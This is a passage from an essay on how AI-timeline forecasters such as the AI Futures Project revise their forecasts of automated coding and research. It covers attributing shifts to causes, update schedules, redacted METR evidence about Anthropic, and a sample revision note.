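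These causes differ in kind. New models add data, while a new version of the measurements changes the instrument, which can alter results for old models too. The doubling time is a parameter that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated from both. The lower requirement is a judgement about what the milestone takes, and Lifland's timeline moved by about as much even though the project lists no such change for him.

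The project didn't publish how much each cause contributed, and that is hard to work out. Take an AI with an 80% horizon of 70 minutes and a constant doubling time. It is 12.3 doublings away from a horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours, and 10.7 doublings away from one working year. The wait is 68 months with the old three-year threshold and doubling time, and 43 months with the new one-year threshold and doubling time. How much of the 25-month difference is due to each change depends on which one the forecaster makes first.

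| Order of changes | Due to the lower requirement | Due to the faster doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement first | 9 months | 16 months |
| Doubling time first | 6 months | 19 months |
| Average of both orders | 7.5 months | 17.5 months |

Averaging over the possible orders is a fair way to divide the total, and it attributes about 30% of the shift to the lower requirement. This calculation is much simpler than the project's own model, in which later doublings can take less time than earlier ones, so it illustrates the method but doesn't give the true shares.

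#### A slight change in August

In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had become slightly shorter. Kokotajlo's AC median had moved about seven months earlier in four and a half months, which is more than a slight change for a date less than two years away. He gave a 10% chance of AC by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, a wide and lopsided range. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

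Part of the shift may have come from the project's decision that month to leave deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would delay the AC beyond 2030, and a 50% chance of an AC by November 2027 if there is no such slowdown. Their overall chance of an AC by that month is 40%. Leaving out the slowdown raises it to 50% and makes November 2027 their median, although they haven't changed their mind. Some of the project's forecasters had already been assuming no slowdown, so readers can't tell how large this effect was.

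The method had changed as well. For the simplest version of the new method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that "uplift minus 1" was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes "uplift minus 1" 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would give November 2027. Changing the doubling time alone could therefore move the date by as much as the whole summer's revision did.

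Forecasters can choose values for such parameters that produce the answer they already believe. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have done so unconsciously. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, although Lifland had seen the simple version's output before he set his. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because the three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date. That agreement would be stronger evidence if people who didn't know his earlier forecast had chosen the values.

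#### The November revision

The new dates in the November post have a clearer cause. Lifland and colleagues say the largest single influence was METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. They expected the SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

One of their methods was to keep the old model's thousands of possible settings but discard every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7-fold speedup they had derived from METR's report. In the remaining futures, the median date for the SAR was February 2027. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the median was later, because fewer of the remaining futures had very fast growth.

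Filtering is Bayes' rule applied to a simulation, but here it treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. It also relies on simulated futures that had very little probability in the August model. Those rare futures may be accurate, or the whole model may be wrong, in which case the rare futures are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had failed and couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

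Their case doesn't depend on the filter. They also estimated when AI would reach the "research taste" (judgement about which ideas are worth trying) that an SAR would need if progress continued at its recent rate without accelerating further, which gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI helps them gave mid-2028. A forecaster who distrusts the model can still revise a timeline substantially based on these results, though they depend on the same few sources about one company.

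### On a schedule or after an event

The project published its April update on 2 April 2026, and five days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026) argued that quarterly posts could no longer keep up with developments. Git is a system programmers use to record every change to software, who made it and why. Under the proposal, each forecaster would keep a file with a probability distribution for an agreed milestone and add a short explanation whenever they changed the numbers.

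The complaint was about the reasons given for the revisions as much as their speed. Kokotajlo's requirement for automated coding was six months in the original scenario's model, then rose to three years, and has now fallen to one year. The author estimated that the last change explained about half of Kokotajlo's April revision. The only published reason for it was that an AI model had impressed him, which is too brief an explanation.

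Kokotajlo replied that, unlike the project's practice, the proposal would put many forecasters on one platform and publish small changes as they happened instead of in quarterly bundles. He thought the project could make the second change on its own by updating its website whenever it liked, but he was wary of promising to do so because he wanted to keep the effort low.

The proposal also shows how quick updates can go wrong. Its author guessed that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about four hours, compared it with 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, and got a doubling time of 34 to 40 days. A commenter objected that the jump might be a one-time gain from a larger model. METR's later figure was 3.1 hours, and Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend. Using a 40-day doubling time in the earlier calculation would have cut the projected wait for one-year tasks from 43 months to 14, based on just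 two models. A public log would make such a revision easy, though it wouldn't require one.

Schedules have the different advantage of making forecasters count the months when little happens. A forecaster who revises only after announcements will mostly revise after jumps, which can push estimates far too high, as the first example showed. A schedule also stops the forecaster from choosing a convenient moment to revise. However, waiting for the scheduled date delays revisions, and schedules slip. The project's second-quarter update came out in mid-August because its staff were busy with other publications.

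Larger organisations face the same trade-off. The International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 as an annual publication, but its leaders published an extra "Key Update" within the year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had gone from a recent development to an everyday tool, and that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25%. A report that needs so much review can't be revised every week, but it can have a shorter supplement.

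Combining scheduled and event-driven revisions seems best. The forecaster revises on a fixed date each quarter, whether or not anything has happened, and names in advance a few events that will prompt an earlier revision, such as a result more than six months ahead of trend. The project already does something close to this. In July, between updates, it added a note to its page grading *AI 2027* that raised the estimated pace from 65% to 75%. The November post came out quickly because its authors considered the subject urgent, and they warned that it might contain errors.

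### Were the November revisions overdue?

The blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the November revisions but thought people should have made many of them months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying their research was speeding up, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find. He said he had made only minor changes himself because he had already made the major ones.

Zvi is claiming that the revision was predictable, which is Nordhaus's objection in another form. His claim is well supported for the autumn. By his account, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and then about 1.7-fold in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. (Both figures cover all causes of acceleration, not only AI.) In August, the project had given a 1.7-fold speedup from AI less than a 4% chance. A forecaster who had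 revised after each of these publications would have needed a smaller revision in November.

Zvi's case is weaker for the months before that. Companies have commercial reasons to say their AI is transforming their research, so confirmation from outsiders with access to internal data is informative. He also reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He treats this as their mistake, but if well-informed people were surprised, the earlier evidence was probably less clear than it looks now. A commentator who says a revision was obvious should be able to point to a dated forecast with numbers in it.

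Zvi also worried that some people were now going too far, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility. A late revision can easily overshoot in this way, because someone embarrassed at having ignored earlier evidence may count it again on top of the new report.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

Most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions remains hidden. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and could disclose whether they depended on redacted material. So readers can take the conclusions as METR's own, though they can't check them.

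Suppose a forecaster gives the SAR a 20% chance of arriving in 2027. They would raise that to 60% if the full evidence were public and as strong as METR's summary suggests, and stay at 20% if it were weaker. If they think there's a 70% chance that the evidence is that strong, their forecast should now be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Staying at 20% until Anthropic publishes everything would make sense only if they were certain that the evidence is weaker than METR's summary suggests.

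The rule about averages applies to hidden evidence too. A reader who expects the redacted pages, on balance, to support faster progress should already have shifted their forecast that way. Saying "I'm at 30%, but I'd probably be at 60% if I could see it" is inconsistent unless there's a fair chance that seeing it would bring the estimate well below 30%.

Readers can easily count hidden evidence several times when several forecasts rely on it. Mother Jones quotes alarmed statements from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, and calls METR's report the most influential new evidence. Suppose the report justifies multiplying the odds of fast progress by four, which would raise a reader's estimate from 20% to 50%. If the reader then gives the same weight to each of two people's forecasts that were revised because of that report, the estimate rises to 94%. The reader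 should give those forecasts extra weight only for what the two people know or have worked out independently of the report.

METR's dependence on Anthropic's cooperation is a reason for caution, as critics told Mother Jones. But more evidence should follow, because Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. A forecaster can treat the November estimate as provisional and say now what a second estimate would have to show.

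### A revision note

When the AI Futures Project explained its longer timelines in January 2026, a reader replied that the reasons for disagreeing with one's past self would be more interesting than the new dates. Those reasons don't always involve new data. Under the project's April update, a commenter corrected his own stated timelines after thinking about them more carefully. A good revision note should include reasons of this kind too.

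Here is an invented note for the Automated Coder, dated 20 November 2026. It uses the project's definition, and the forecast is void if deliberate slowdowns delay the leading companies by more than six months in total.

| Arrival | Forecast of 15 August | Forecast of 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 1% |
| 2027 | 20% | 34% |
| 2028 | 20% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 12% |
| 2030 | 10% | 7% |
| Later or never | 30% | 21% |
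| Median | April 2029 | August 2028 |

The chance of an AC by the end of 2028 has risen from 45% to 60%. The note divides those 15 points by cause:

| Cause | Effect on the chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Three months passed without an AC | −2 points |
| New data: METR's estimate for Anthropic, given less weight because of the redactions | +11 points |
| Changed parameter: uplift needed for an AC lowered from 30 to 20 | +6 points |
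| Changed definition or condition | None |
| Further thought without new data | None |

The note should state the order in which the forecaster made these changes, since a different order would give slightly different shares. It should also give the reason for the lower uplift, so that critics who reject that reason can subtract six points and keep the rest.

The note ends with the result that would reverse the revision. The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 166 in September 2026, and at 15 points a year it would reach about 178 by the end of June 2027. The forecaster gives a 40% chance that the score will be no higher than 180 by then, and promises to return to a forecast of 45% if so. If the score is above 180, the forecast will rise to 70%, which includes the possibility that an AC has already arrived. The weighted average of the two forecasts, 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 70%,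 is 60%, the same as the new forecast. If the average had been 65%, the forecaster would have had to raise the new forecast before publishing the note.
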